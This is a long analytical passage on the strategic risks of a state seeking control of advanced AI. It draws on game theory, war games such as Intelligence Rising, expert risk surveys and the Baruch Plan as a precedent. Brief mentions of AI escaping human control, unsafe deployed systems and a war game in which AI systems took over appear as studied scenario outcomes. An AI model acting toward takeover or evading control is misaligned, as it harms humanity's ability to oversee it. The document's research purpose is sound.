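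A state could go further by offering a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that would make trampling rivals difficult or impossible even if a later government wanted to do it. This could make an ordinary AI programme less frightening, but a protective bidder cannot use it, because giving up the power to coerce would end the bid. A government that had truly given up after its bid stalled could offer such a guarantee, which might need to hold for only a few years if rivals expected to catch up by then.

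Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare to survive the transition to AGI whatever course it takes. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. The goal is to avoid a strategic disaster during the transition and keep as many options as possible open for later, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

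Rideout suits a world in which nobody knows how close a rival is, because most of its measures would be worth having anyway. It would also limit the damage from somebody else's failed bid. It is less certain how rivals would interpret it. Mueller argues elsewhere that most measures to protect an AI industry add little offensive power, so they should not frighten anyone much. Systems that counter an adversary's weapons are more ambiguous, because one that can disable a rival's drones in defence can also disable them at the start of an invasion. Resilience also would not remove the rival's fear of what the protected AI might eventually do.

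### Whether a fast approach is safer

Unlike most of this literature, political scientist Sarah Kreps's chapter in the RAND and Perry World House volume argues that the race and the arrival of AGI are less dangerous than a long period before AGI arrives in which states cannot tell what their rivals have and assume the worst. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union, deeply uncertain about each other, went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Moving quickly would shorten the dangerous period if governments could follow each other's progress through published test results and estimates of computing power.

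She also expects AGI to reduce misunderstandings once it exists. It could simulate how a blockade or sanctions would look to the other side, and warn leaders about effects they had missed. Rival states could run separate systems that share some methods, which would make their forecasts more similar even if their aims still differed.

Kreps's argument implies that a stalled protective bid prolongs the period she fears, because outsiders know that a state has sought control but cannot tell how near it came or whether it has stopped. That is a reason to expect partial failure to be harmful. The same argument could tempt a bidder to finish as fast as possible, but Kreps's case for speed depends on openness, and a bidder that fears sabotage will be fast and secret. She acknowledges that a state may lose by revealing its progress while its rival conceals its own.

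Her conclusion is hard to reconcile with that of Burdette and Demelash, who think leaders are more likely to attack if they expect rapid change. They disagree partly about what causes wars. Better information prevents wars that begin with a misunderstanding, but not those that begin with a commitment problem. A fast and open approach to ordinary AGI might therefore calm a nervous rival, but the same approach to world control would confirm its fears.

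Brundage objects to speed for a different reason, which is that companies under pressure already cut corners on safety, and the consequences will grow as armies adopt their products. He predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Progress since then has been closer to Brundage's timetable, so the long wait that worries Kreps now looks less likely, at least before the first systems that governments would recognise as AGI. After those systems arrive, there could still be a long standoff with no state in control.

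### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

All these fears assume that an AI leader could overpower a nuclear state. James Fearon, whose work on the causes of war underlies many of the game models, thinks it almost certainly could not. In his chapter in the same volume, he argues that the leader would need either to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once or to build a nearly perfect defence against them.

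A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at the same time, and the attacker could not test the plan beforehand. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear weapons and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent for each weapon, there is almost a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives and could hit a city.

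The defender can also make the task harder by building decoys, disconnecting its control systems from outside networks, or choosing its movements at random so that no intelligence could predict them. Missile submarines could shelter in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of foreign navies. If missile defences became perfect, a state could smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs. Russia is developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently partly in response to American missile defence.

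The calculation above fails if a single cause could disable every weapon at once, as when an attacker takes over the communications that carry launch orders. Fearon expects such an effect to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications were restored. He allows an exception for an AI that could control people's minds, though he thinks it would create bigger problems than a change in the nuclear balance. His case is persuasive about the near future and about countries with large, well-hidden arsenals. It is less conclusive about superintelligence, because he has to guess which obstacles would stop a system that nobody can yet describe.

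If Fearon is right, a protective bid against nuclear powers would very probably stall. He compares a war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, won by the stronger side, and a crisis between nuclear states to an auction, won by the side willing to accept more risk of nuclear war. North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and 7 per cent of America's, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion by either. A government facing the loss of its independence would accept more risk than a guardian that only wanted to inspect its laboratories.

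Rivals would also have less reason to attack the project, since their weapons would protect them even if it succeeded. But they would have to believe this, and Mueller points out that leaders act on what they expect, whether or not it is technically possible. Fearon himself expects smaller improvements in finding and hitting missiles to set off a costly nuclear arms race, as states restore their ability to retaliate.

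Fearon thinks the worst consequence of AGI for security would be terrorists and other small groups learning to make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. The United States and China have a common interest in preventing that, as the United States and the Soviet Union had in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. But AI and biotechnology would be much harder to control because they have so many peaceful uses. Engineered plagues are also one of the main dangers that a guardian is supposed to remove. On Fearon's account, a bidder would risk the cooperation that might contain these plagues in pursuit of a dominance that nuclear weapons would prevent it from achieving.

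## War games and expert surveys

In a war game, players act as governments and companies and choose what their side does, and a facilitator decides what happens as a result. Unlike the mathematical models, a war game doesn't require anyone to specify beforehand how much a government values victory, but it relies on the facilitator's judgement for much of what the models calculate with equations. Surveys ask experts for their estimates without any role-play. Either method could help estimate two numbers that affect whether a bid is worth making: f, the chance that it partially fails, and d, the existential risk that a partial failure adds.

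### How Intelligence Rising works

In 2017, researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing a role-playing exercise about the race to build advanced AI, which they later turned into a tabletop game called Intelligence Rising. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what three of the game's designers saw while running 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

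Four teams usually take part. Two play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Most teams have two or three members. Each turn stands for two years:

1. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything from offering a treaty to blockading an island.
2. It divides its research effort among the technologies on a chart, where basic advances unlock later ones.
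3. The teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and can keep their own secret.
4. The facilitator works out all the results together, sometimes by rolling dice, and adjusts each team's budget and its military, cyber and "soft" power.

The chart ends in "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that reaches it can deploy its system or hold back, and a dice roll usually determines whether the system is safe. If several teams deploy, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough for a bad ending. A game takes four to five hours. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), Gruetzemacher said the designers had spent a lot of time trying to shorten it, without success.

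The three facilitators had filled in reports on only 17 of the 43 games. For the study, each reviewed the reports on their own games and listed what they had learned. A colleague who had not run any of the games then led them in sorting their answers into common themes. The findings are therefore the recollections of people who designed the game, ran it and wrote the study, as they acknowledge. They had also been exchanging lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent observers.

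### Races, attacks and broken agreements

Gruetzemacher and colleagues give most of their frequencies in words:

| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| Companies raced each other when all research was public | Almost always |
| Governments raced through companies, for example by funding them | Most games |
| Governments competed directly, often after nationalising companies | A large minority of games |
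| The side that was behind attacked to stop the leader | "Quite a few" games |
| China seized Taiwan's chip factories, mainly for computing power | About a third of the most recent games |
| A government used nuclear weapons | A few games |
| Governments agreed to slow the final stage or develop the AI jointly | A few games, usually with at least one cheat |
| A team delayed deployment because of immediate safety concerns | Never |

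The frequency of races is weak evidence, because the designers built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. The attacks are stronger evidence, because no rule requires the losing side to attack. Typically one bloc, such as China and Tencent, found that the other was close to the final technology and tried to stop or steal it with a cyberattack. Sometimes the losing side used military force. Burdette and Demelash, by contrast, judged a war over AGI to be unlikely.

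According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the side that was behind was likely to feel justified in attacking. Unless a treaty protected its independence, it could see the other side's AI as a threat to its existence. The facilitators often saw a team work very carefully on AI safety and still fail because a rival started a conflict to avoid living under that team's permanent dominance.

This finding is the closest in the study to a protective bid. A developer's caution may reassure people who fear that AI will escape human control, but it does not reassure a government that fears the developer. The facilitators concluded that an agreement guaranteeing the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments was critical to a good outcome. A protective bidder could promise not to interfere with a rival's laws or leaders, but it could not promise to leave the rival's laboratories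 alone.

After the teams signed a treaty on AI, the facilitator asked each in private whether it would comply. Usually at least one team with a large research programme chose to cheat. In some games the deception came out, the agreement collapsed and the two blocs fought in the closing minutes. Games that ended better tended to include a pause before the final technology, or several turns of building trust followed by a treaty with strict inspections.

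American elections also damaged trust, especially when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican and other governments could no longer rely on earlier commitments. Patell and Guest similarly worry that a promise may not outlast the government that made it. But the facilitators noticed that even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other, so the disruption may partly reflect how players imagined the new president.

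The facilitators found that amassing cyber power was often more destabilising than amassing conventional military power, perhaps because teams could build cyberweapons, but not armies, in secret. If the same is true outside the game, military budgets and warhead counts would not reflect some of the most dangerous damage from a stalled bid for dominance.

### Cutting off the chips

Players often fought over computer chips. When China took Taiwan's factories, Western companies lost much of their supply and fell well behind. China could gain if it managed to restart production. A blockade had milder effects, but it still slowed American research and provoked a response that made the world less stable, even when neither side escalated further.

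Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that supply disruptions generally slowed AI without stopping it, and caused instability and mistrust. A government that tries to stop a rival this way suffers most of the harm of a confrontation but only delays the rival. A protective bidder that relied on chips to control everyone else's AI could likewise end up with angry rivals who had been set back a few years.

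The game's rules may partly explain this result, because other teams can reduce a team's research capacity score, but a team with a lower score can still make progress. A real chip shortage might do more harm if a company needed very many chips at once to train a competitive system, and less if it had a stockpile or found a way to train with fewer chips.

### How the games ended

Few games had a single winner. Occasionally a team gained enough cyber power for a decisive strategic advantage before anyone reached the final technology, which ended the game. More often, several teams reached it on the last turn, which produced a multipolar world if all their systems were safe. Catastrophe came from an unsafe system or a war.

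Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe these endings in words and do not count how many games produced a stable guardian, a catastrophe or a stalemate. Even a count of stalemates would not be a reliable count of partial failures, because the game usually stops soon after the final technology appears, and most of the harm in a partial failure comes in the following decades. If a game ends with several powers holding safe AI, they might have signed a treaty or started a new arms race in the next turn.

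Even a complete count would leave a wide range for f. If 19 of the 43 games, or 44 per cent, had ended in partial failure, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 29 to 59 per cent. In the earlier worked example, a d of 4.4 points makes the bid break even when f is about 45 per cent, near the middle of that range. The confidence interval also assumes that the games were independent, which they were not, because the same three people ran them and compared notes.

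No one ran the same games without a bid for comparison. A useful experiment would randomly assign similar groups of players to two versions of the game. In half the games, one team would begin with a public plan to gain control of all advanced AI, and in the other half it would have the same technology but no such plan. The difference in treaties, attacks and military spending after several more turns would be some evidence of the harm a bid does.

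### Other games about advanced AI

The AI 2027 scenario, a detailed story about how AI might overtake human abilities within a few years, has one ending in which the race continues and one in which developers slow down. *AI 2027*, an online teaching guide to the scenario, reports that the scenario drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The two endings are the authors' best guesses about where different choices would lead, and do not show how many of the exercises ended each way. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, offers on its *About Us* page to run the exercise for other groups.

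Two plays of this exercise, with slightly different roles, had opposite results. In one, the players made the American government unusually competent and concerned about AI. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the other, the competent and concerned government was China's, which found American dominance of AI as unacceptable as human extinction. China had much less leverage than the United States, and the AIs won easily. Two games are weak evidence, but neither ended in a long standoff, and the way the organisers defined one government seems to have mattered a great deal.

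RAND has run hundreds of simulations about AGI. Its *"Day After" AGI Games* presents them as a way for officials and business leaders to practise decisions and test strategies. In each, players face an urgent crisis for the United States that might also be a step towards a world transformed by AI, and a facilitator plays the president's national security adviser. Each exercise covers only the response to one crisis, so it does not continue to an eventual outcome such as a guardian, a catastrophe or a stalemate.

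These exercises are more useful for learning which beliefs make people aggressive. In the sessions described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players who expected the first country to reach AGI to gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Burdette and Demelash had reached a similar conclusion by analysing the incentives for a preventive attack. The players' reactions to an invented crisis give that conclusion some support, but the support is not independent, because RAND produced both studies. The sessions also do not show how many real officials expect such an advantage.

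### Why games invite drama

Attacks are more likely near the end of a war game than in a real crisis. Players won't face retaliation after the game ends, they have only a few hours to do something interesting, and nobody dies if they misjudge a threat. Governments expect to deal with each other for decades, and models of repeated play suggest that this can restrain them.

No team in Intelligence Rising delayed deployment for safety, although the facilitators offered almost every team that choice and many players knew a good deal about AI risk. The final turn may explain this too, because a team that waited could run out of time to win. But real companies and governments also face deadlines, such as an election or a rival's product launch, so the result is not just an effect of the game.

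The designers of Intelligence Rising added to the pressure by making AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, so that players would take rapid progress seriously. Such rapid progress leaves a losing side little time to catch up, which makes an attack more tempting. By 2024, the designers thought the pace they had chosen had turned out to be surprisingly realistic.

A designer can also change a game that has too little conflict. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a war game in which AI systems played two nuclear-armed countries in a border crisis. Neither side escalated in the first two rounds, and one side then received a new objective. Changing the conditions like this is a sensible way to find out what causes escalation, but a poor way to estimate how often crises escalate, because a designer who keeps adjusting the conditions will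 probably find some that lead to war.

The choice of players also matters. Of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and eight entirely online. Five were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to know and worry about AI risk. Most players were American or European, and many were less comfortable playing China than playing a Western government. They tended to portray China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, which is evidence of their own views of China and only indirect evidence about China itself.

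Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, recalls a closed-door crisis simulation with an American and a Chinese team. The Americans believed they were signalling restraint, but the Chinese team thought the Americans were preparing for combat. This was one simulation, and it did not concern a bid for control. But if a rival can mistake restraint for preparation for combat, it could easily mistake the end of a bid for a change of tactics.

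### What surveys ask

Surveys put no pressure on respondents to act, but their questions rarely match the inputs to the calculation. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. One question was how likely they thought future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean about 16 per cent.

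This figure mostly counts toward r, the risk that humanity faces without a bid. It covers only AI, and it includes any harm from races that respondents expected to happen anyway. It cannot be used to estimate how much a particular bid would raise or lower the risk.

Some respondents answered a differently worded question, about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI systems. Their median answer was 10 per cent, higher than for the broader question, although one cause of a disaster cannot be more likely than the disaster from all causes together. Describing how extinction might happen may have made it easier to imagine. A survey that described a stalled bid in vivid detail could inflate f in the same way.

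The researchers also disagreed about how fast AI should progress. In the survey question that came closest to the subject of racing, Grace and colleagues asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose a slower pace than the present one and about 38 per cent chose a faster pace. The answers are weak evidence of views on protective bids, because a respondent might want faster progress to cure diseases without wanting governments to race for military dominance.

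In 2022, Ezra Karger and colleagues held a forecasting tournament that produced lower estimates of total risk. About half of the 169 participants were "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events, and most of the rest were experts on particular dangers. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent, and the median expert put it at 6 per cent. The participants exchanged arguments for months but barely changed each other's minds.

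These estimates would greatly change the worked example, in which a bid has a 40 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. If r is 1 per cent, even a perfect guardian lowers total risk by only 0.4 points on average, while the chance of catastrophe adds about 5. If r is 6 per cent, the guardian lowers risk by 2.4 points and the chance of catastrophe adds 4.7. The bid is therefore a mistake on either estimate, even if partial failure does no harm. A supporter could object that extinction is narrower than existential catastrophe, which also includes permanent tyranny, and could doubt forecasts from 2022 because AI has since advanced faster than many forecasters expected.

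Estimates of war are harder to use. In late 2024 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, asked 357 strategists and foresight specialists what they expected by 2035. About 40 per cent expected another world war, and about 65 per cent expected China to try to take Taiwan by force. Neither figure measures the chance of a war between the United States and China, because a world war could begin in Europe and the United States might stay out of a war over Taiwan.

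The 40 per cent figure is also a share of respondents, not a probability. If respondents predicted a world war only when they thought it more likely than not, the figure is consistent with an average estimate anywhere between about 20 and about 70 per cent. The average would be about 20 per cent if those who predicted war put it barely above even odds and everyone else thought it impossible. It would be about 70 per cent if those who predicted war were certain of it and everyone else put it just below even odds.

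None of these questions covers a stalled bid or the likelihood that one state will gain a decisive strategic advantage. To estimate d, a survey would have to ask each expert for the probability of existential catastrophe if a named state had sought control and failed, and the probability if it had never tried. The question should also specify how the bid failed, because that affects the harm.

### What an average can hide

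An average of such answers could still mislead. Suppose half the experts think a bid has a 20 per cent chance of partial failure (f), which would add 2 percentage points of existential risk (d). The other half think the chance is 70 per cent and the added risk is 13 points. The averages are then 45 per cent for f and 7.5 points for d, although no expert in the survey believes either number.

Multiplying these two averages gives about 3.4 points of expected harm from partial failure. But the optimists expect 0.4 points and the pessimists 9.1, which average about 4.8. Multiplying the averages understates the harm the experts expect by about 1.4 points, because the people who think failure most likely also think it most harmful. That pattern is plausible, since someone who expects rivals to resist a bid fiercely has reason to expect both that it will stall and that the hostility will last.

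A median has a different weakness, which is that an estimate of expected harm based on it ignores how high the highest answers are. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, a minority gave very high answers, so the mean probability of extinction or disempowerment was about three times the median. Using the mean instead lets a small number of alarmed respondents have a large effect. Publishing the whole range would let readers see the disagreement, and multiplying each expert's own f by their own d before averaging would avoid the error in the example.

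## The American atomic monopoly and the Baruch Plan

The United States made something close to a bid for control between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs. In June 1946 it proposed that an international authority take over every dangerous use of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, tested its own bomb three years later, and entered an arms race with the United States that lasted about four decades.

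The American proposal only partly fits the definition of a protective bid. The authority it proposed would have controlled a single technology, whereas a singleton would also control taxes and territory. The United States also promised to give up its own bombs eventually. But the authority was meant to stop any state from building the one weapon that could threaten the new order. Soviet officials expected Americans to run it, so they saw it as a plan for American domination.

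### An authority that would own the mines

Scientists were proposing international control before the first bomb was ready. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr told Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 that only international control could prevent an arms race. In September of that year, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the State Department asked a board of consultants what the United States should propose to the commission.

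The board's answer was *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report after the two officials who oversaw it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, wrote most of it. As Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history written to draw lessons for AI, the board did not think inspections would be enough. A reactor can produce both electricity and plutonium for bombs, so an inspector who found one would have to guess what its owner intended.

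The board therefore wanted a new Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, to own and run everything dangerous: the uranium mines, the refineries and the plants that made bomb material. Governments could keep civilian power stations and research under licence. Any government that refined its own uranium would be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to guess its intentions.

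The authority would also spread its plants across many countries. If the agreement collapsed, each great power could seize the plants on its own soil, and all of them would start the resulting race from roughly the same position. Few later proposals for controlling a technology have included such direct provisions for their own failure. The United States would give up its lead, but the board argued that it would lose this anyway. According to Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, control would only speed up the end of a monopoly that would "inevitably disappear".

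The plan had a technical weakness. Oppenheimer hoped engineers could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in a form of uranium or plutonium that would make it useless for bombs, so that the authority could hand it out safely. Other scientists soon called this impractical, and denaturing has never worked well enough to separate peaceful from military uses.

### Who would go first

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the proposal. Baruch said he would not be a mere "messenger boy" for the board and rewrote parts of its plan. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for any state that broke the rules and said that no member of the Security Council should be able to use its veto to protect an offender. He also left more of the mining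 and refining to private companies.

Baruch defended the limit on the veto by arguing that there would be little time to respond to a violation. Once the authority had built plants around the world, a government that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. A Security Council debate could take up much of that time, and a veto could block action until the bomb was built.

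Critics thought Baruch was wrong to insist on abolishing the veto. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whether or not it had a veto. Abolishing the veto would therefore have gained the United States little, but it would have taken away the Soviet Union's only protection in an organisation full of America's allies. Baruch had told the American public that abolishing it was vital, which made it hard for him to give way.

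The order of concessions mattered more. The plan would take effect in stages, and one of the authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, which would require the Soviet government to reveal its deposits and admit foreign surveyors. The United States would release information as the plan progressed, but it would keep making bombs until the whole control system, including punishments, was working. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn what it wanted to know and then withdraw. Wallace told Truman that the Russians had only two cards, their scientific progress and their uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to play.

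Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days after Baruch's speech with a plan that reversed Baruch's order and put disarmament first. The United States would destroy its bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each country would punish its own offenders, and the veto would stay.

Each side was asking the other to trust a promise that nobody could enforce, which is the commitment problem Fearon and Powell describe. Smaller steps might have helped a little, but only the American concession could be reversed. If the deal collapsed, the United States could rebuild the handful of bombs it had destroyed, while the Soviet Union could not take back the secrets it had revealed.

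### Why Stalin refused

In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe quote Gromyko as saying forty years later that Stalin would never have abandoned work on a Soviet bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would keep the American ones.

Inspection itself endangered the Soviet Union, because American bombers could have used a map of its atomic sites to find their targets. Stalin also did not want foreigners travelling around a closed country. The physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, thought that any international authority would probably be American in practice. *Pravda* asked why the United States should keep making bombs through most of the process.

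Soviet leaders still took care to look reasonable. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables from Stalin's papers. In November 1946 his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, warned him that the Soviet position looked weak because it did not address inspection, and Stalin agreed to propose permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Since work on the Soviet bomb never slowed, the cables suggest that the government wanted to deny the Americans a propaganda victory while it finished the bomb. They are also consistent, though less so, with a government that wanted an agreement on its own terms.

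Neither side moved in six months of talks, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. At the end of December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. OSTI's *international control*, a US government history, describes the plan as a "dead letter" by early 1947.

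### Half-hearted supporters and badly informed ones

American support was also weaker than it looked. Zaidi and Dafoe find that radical schemes for control can win wide support, but that this support is often "tenuous and cynical". James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, took up international control after finding that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. He set up the committee behind the Acheson–Lilienthal Report partly to keep atomic policy out of the hands of Congress. Other officials hoped that talks would please the public and that the Soviet Union would take the blame when they failed. By the middle of 1946, about when Baruch gave his speech, the administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda.

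Public and official support for cooperation fell quickly after newspapers revealed in February 1946 that Soviet spies had been after atomic secrets. Even Oppenheimer changed his mind, and in 1947 he went to see Baruch's successor to ask that the United States withdraw from the talks.

Secrecy made matters worse by leaving policymakers with a false idea of their lead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb. He relied partly on a secret effort to buy up uranium, which he claimed in December 1945 had captured 97 per cent of world output. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard expected a much shorter monopoly, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing the point properly, and Truman believed Groves. The Soviet Union found the ore it needed and tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima.

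The same rules hid how small the American arsenal was. In January 1946 military planners drew up a war plan that needed 196 bombs. At the end of that year the country had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few there were.

These mistakes affected the negotiations. A government that expects to lead for twenty years has little reason to make a painful compromise, and Baruch's team preferred no agreement to one that gave up more. If they had expected the monopoly to end in 1949, a compromise would have seemed like less of a sacrifice. It probably still would have failed, given Stalin's position, but any secretive project could repeat the error.

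### Calls to use the monopoly while it lasted

Some Americans, including Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, argued for using force to stop the Soviet Union from building an atomic bomb. In a 1949 book, the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the United States would bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly said that if others wanted to bomb the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today.

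The most surprising of these voices was Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher known to many as a pacifist. He feared that a nuclear arms race would end in a war far worse than the last one, and thought only a world government could prevent it. From October 1945 he argued that the Western powers should form an alliance, invite the Soviet Union to join, and threaten war if it refused.

Russell's meaning has been disputed ever since. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes calling for an unconditional attack, which Russell never did, from calling for one if the Soviets rejected international control. Until 1948 Russell usually said that the Soviets would probably give in. Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that even the conditional call did not advocate preventive war, because the threat was meant to avoid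 fighting.

Both defences are weakest for a private letter, *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948* (Russell, 1948), in which Russell wrote that he did not expect the Russians to yield without war. He thought they would overrun Western Europe, which would be "lost to civilization for centuries", and that war would still be worthwhile. Perkins finds no other statement by Russell that goes so far. In any case, the distinction between a threat and a plan to attack would not have reassured officials in Moscow, who had to prepare for the threat to be carried out.

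Some invented numbers make Russell's argument easier to judge. Suppose a war before the Soviets had the bomb would kill 10 million people and one afterwards would kill 200 million. Even if the Soviets were certain to reject the ultimatum, issuing it would save lives on average as long as the later war was more than 5 per cent likely. Russell later put the odds of war at six to four. At those odds, the expected toll of the later war would be 120 million, and almost any way of preventing it looked justified.

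The later war did not come, though this alone does not prove the estimate wrong, because the world may have been lucky. But the calculation also assumes that one short war would settle the question for good, and there were strong reasons to doubt this. The victors would have had to occupy the largest country on Earth and keep it from rearming. NSC-68, the National Security Council's policy paper of April 1950, rejected a surprise attack partly because it would horrify many Americans and their allies, making it hard to build a satisfactory world order afterwards.

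Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States never attacked:

- It had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, with too few trained crews and poor facilities for assembling and delivering them.
- It did not know where many of the Soviet atomic plants were.
- The Soviet army could have occupied much of Europe in reply.
- The public was tired of war and wanted the troops home.
- Officials thought the monopoly would last, and that alliances and economic aid could contain Soviet expansion in the meantime.

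The strategists Russell consulted told him in 1948 that in a few years the West would be stronger and the Soviet Union would still have no bomb. The Soviet Union had one about 15 months after he passed on their advice. Talk of preventive war then grew louder, although such a war had already become more dangerous. In 1950 TIME's *Background For War* set out the case that America's effective lead would never again be as large.

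The reasons for American restraint also weaken Mateusz's prediction that the United States would not attack a rival to keep a lead in AI. Moral objections and war-weariness mattered, but so did a shortage of bombs and of information about targets. A state with a strong lead in AI might face neither shortage, especially if it could attack through computer networks.

### Four decades of arms and crises

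The Soviet test of August 1949 surprised most American planners. The United States responded by developing the hydrogen bomb, which it tested in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable weapon in 1955. Britain joined the nuclear powers in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The number of warheads grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. The American arsenal peaked at about 31,000 in the 1960s and the Soviet one at about 40,000 in the 1980s.

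Several crises could have led to the use of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, while the United States still had its atomic monopoly, and the Korean War killed more than two million people between 1950 and 1953. The most dangerous crisis came in October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy later put the chance of war at between one in three and even. By some accounts, officers on a Soviet submarine that American forces were harassing came close to firing a nuclear torpedo. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

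Judged by the four marks of partial failure, the period after the talks looks like this:

| Mark | What happened | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Arms buildup | Tens of thousands of warheads on each side | Strong |
| Broken trust | Former American supporters of control gave up on talks, but Stalin had never accepted inspectors in the first place | Moderate |
| Damaged institutions | The UN commission stopped work in 1949 and the General Assembly dissolved it in 1952, but the United Nations survived | Moderate |
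| Entrenched hostility | Truman left office and Stalin died in early 1953, and the rivalry outlasted both by more than 30 years | Strong |

### How much the failed plan added

These marks measure the whole Cold War, and the Baruch Plan may have caused very little of it. By the time Baruch presented the plan, the American and Soviet governments had already quarrelled over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran. Churchill had given his "Iron Curtain" speech, and the diplomat George Kennan had sent Washington his "Long Telegram", which argued against cooperating with Moscow. Both countries continued their bomb programmes throughout the talks. If the United States had proposed nothing in 1946, the arms race would very probably have followed much the same course.

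Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. They think the plan would have failed even with clearer policymaking, and that success would have required something as drastic as Stalin dying in 1945 or the Soviet Union being content as the junior power. If so, Baruch's changes to the board's proposal did limited damage, since Stalin would almost certainly have refused the original too.

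The plan could still have added some danger. Its demand for an early survey of uranium confirmed Soviet fears about the purpose of inspection. Its rejection let American hawks say that Moscow had turned down a generous offer, and it gave Eliot the terms of his ultimatum. Russell wrote in 1948 that he had urged a threat of war "as soon as Russia rejected the Baruch proposals". But he had made much the same proposal in October 1945, eight months before the Baruch Plan was presented, so even in his case the plan's failure supported a view he already held.

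The bomb itself is more likely to have changed Soviet behaviour. Soviet scientists had been working on a small atomic project during the war, but Stalin made it an emergency only after Hiroshima. If the bid includes the whole monopoly, with the secret American project and the two bombings, it can be blamed for part of the arms race. The Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb eventually anyway, so the bid would be to blame more for the speed and fear of the race than for its existence.

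Suppose, for illustration, that the Cold War standoff added 10 percentage points of existential risk. If the failed plan caused a twentieth of that, its d was 0.5 points. If the monopoly as a whole caused a third, its d was about 3.3 points, not far below the 4.4 that cancelled the gain from the bid in the earlier worked example. Neither fraction can be observed, as the discussion of baselines showed. The case supports a modest conclusion about failed offers of control and a more worrying one about secret projects to gain a decisive weapon.

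### What the stalemate made possible

There is a more hopeful reading of the same history. Once both sides could destroy each other, neither could gain much by attacking, and the great powers have not fought an all-out war since 1945. Governments that could not agree on an authority to own the mines were later able to agree on narrower measures:

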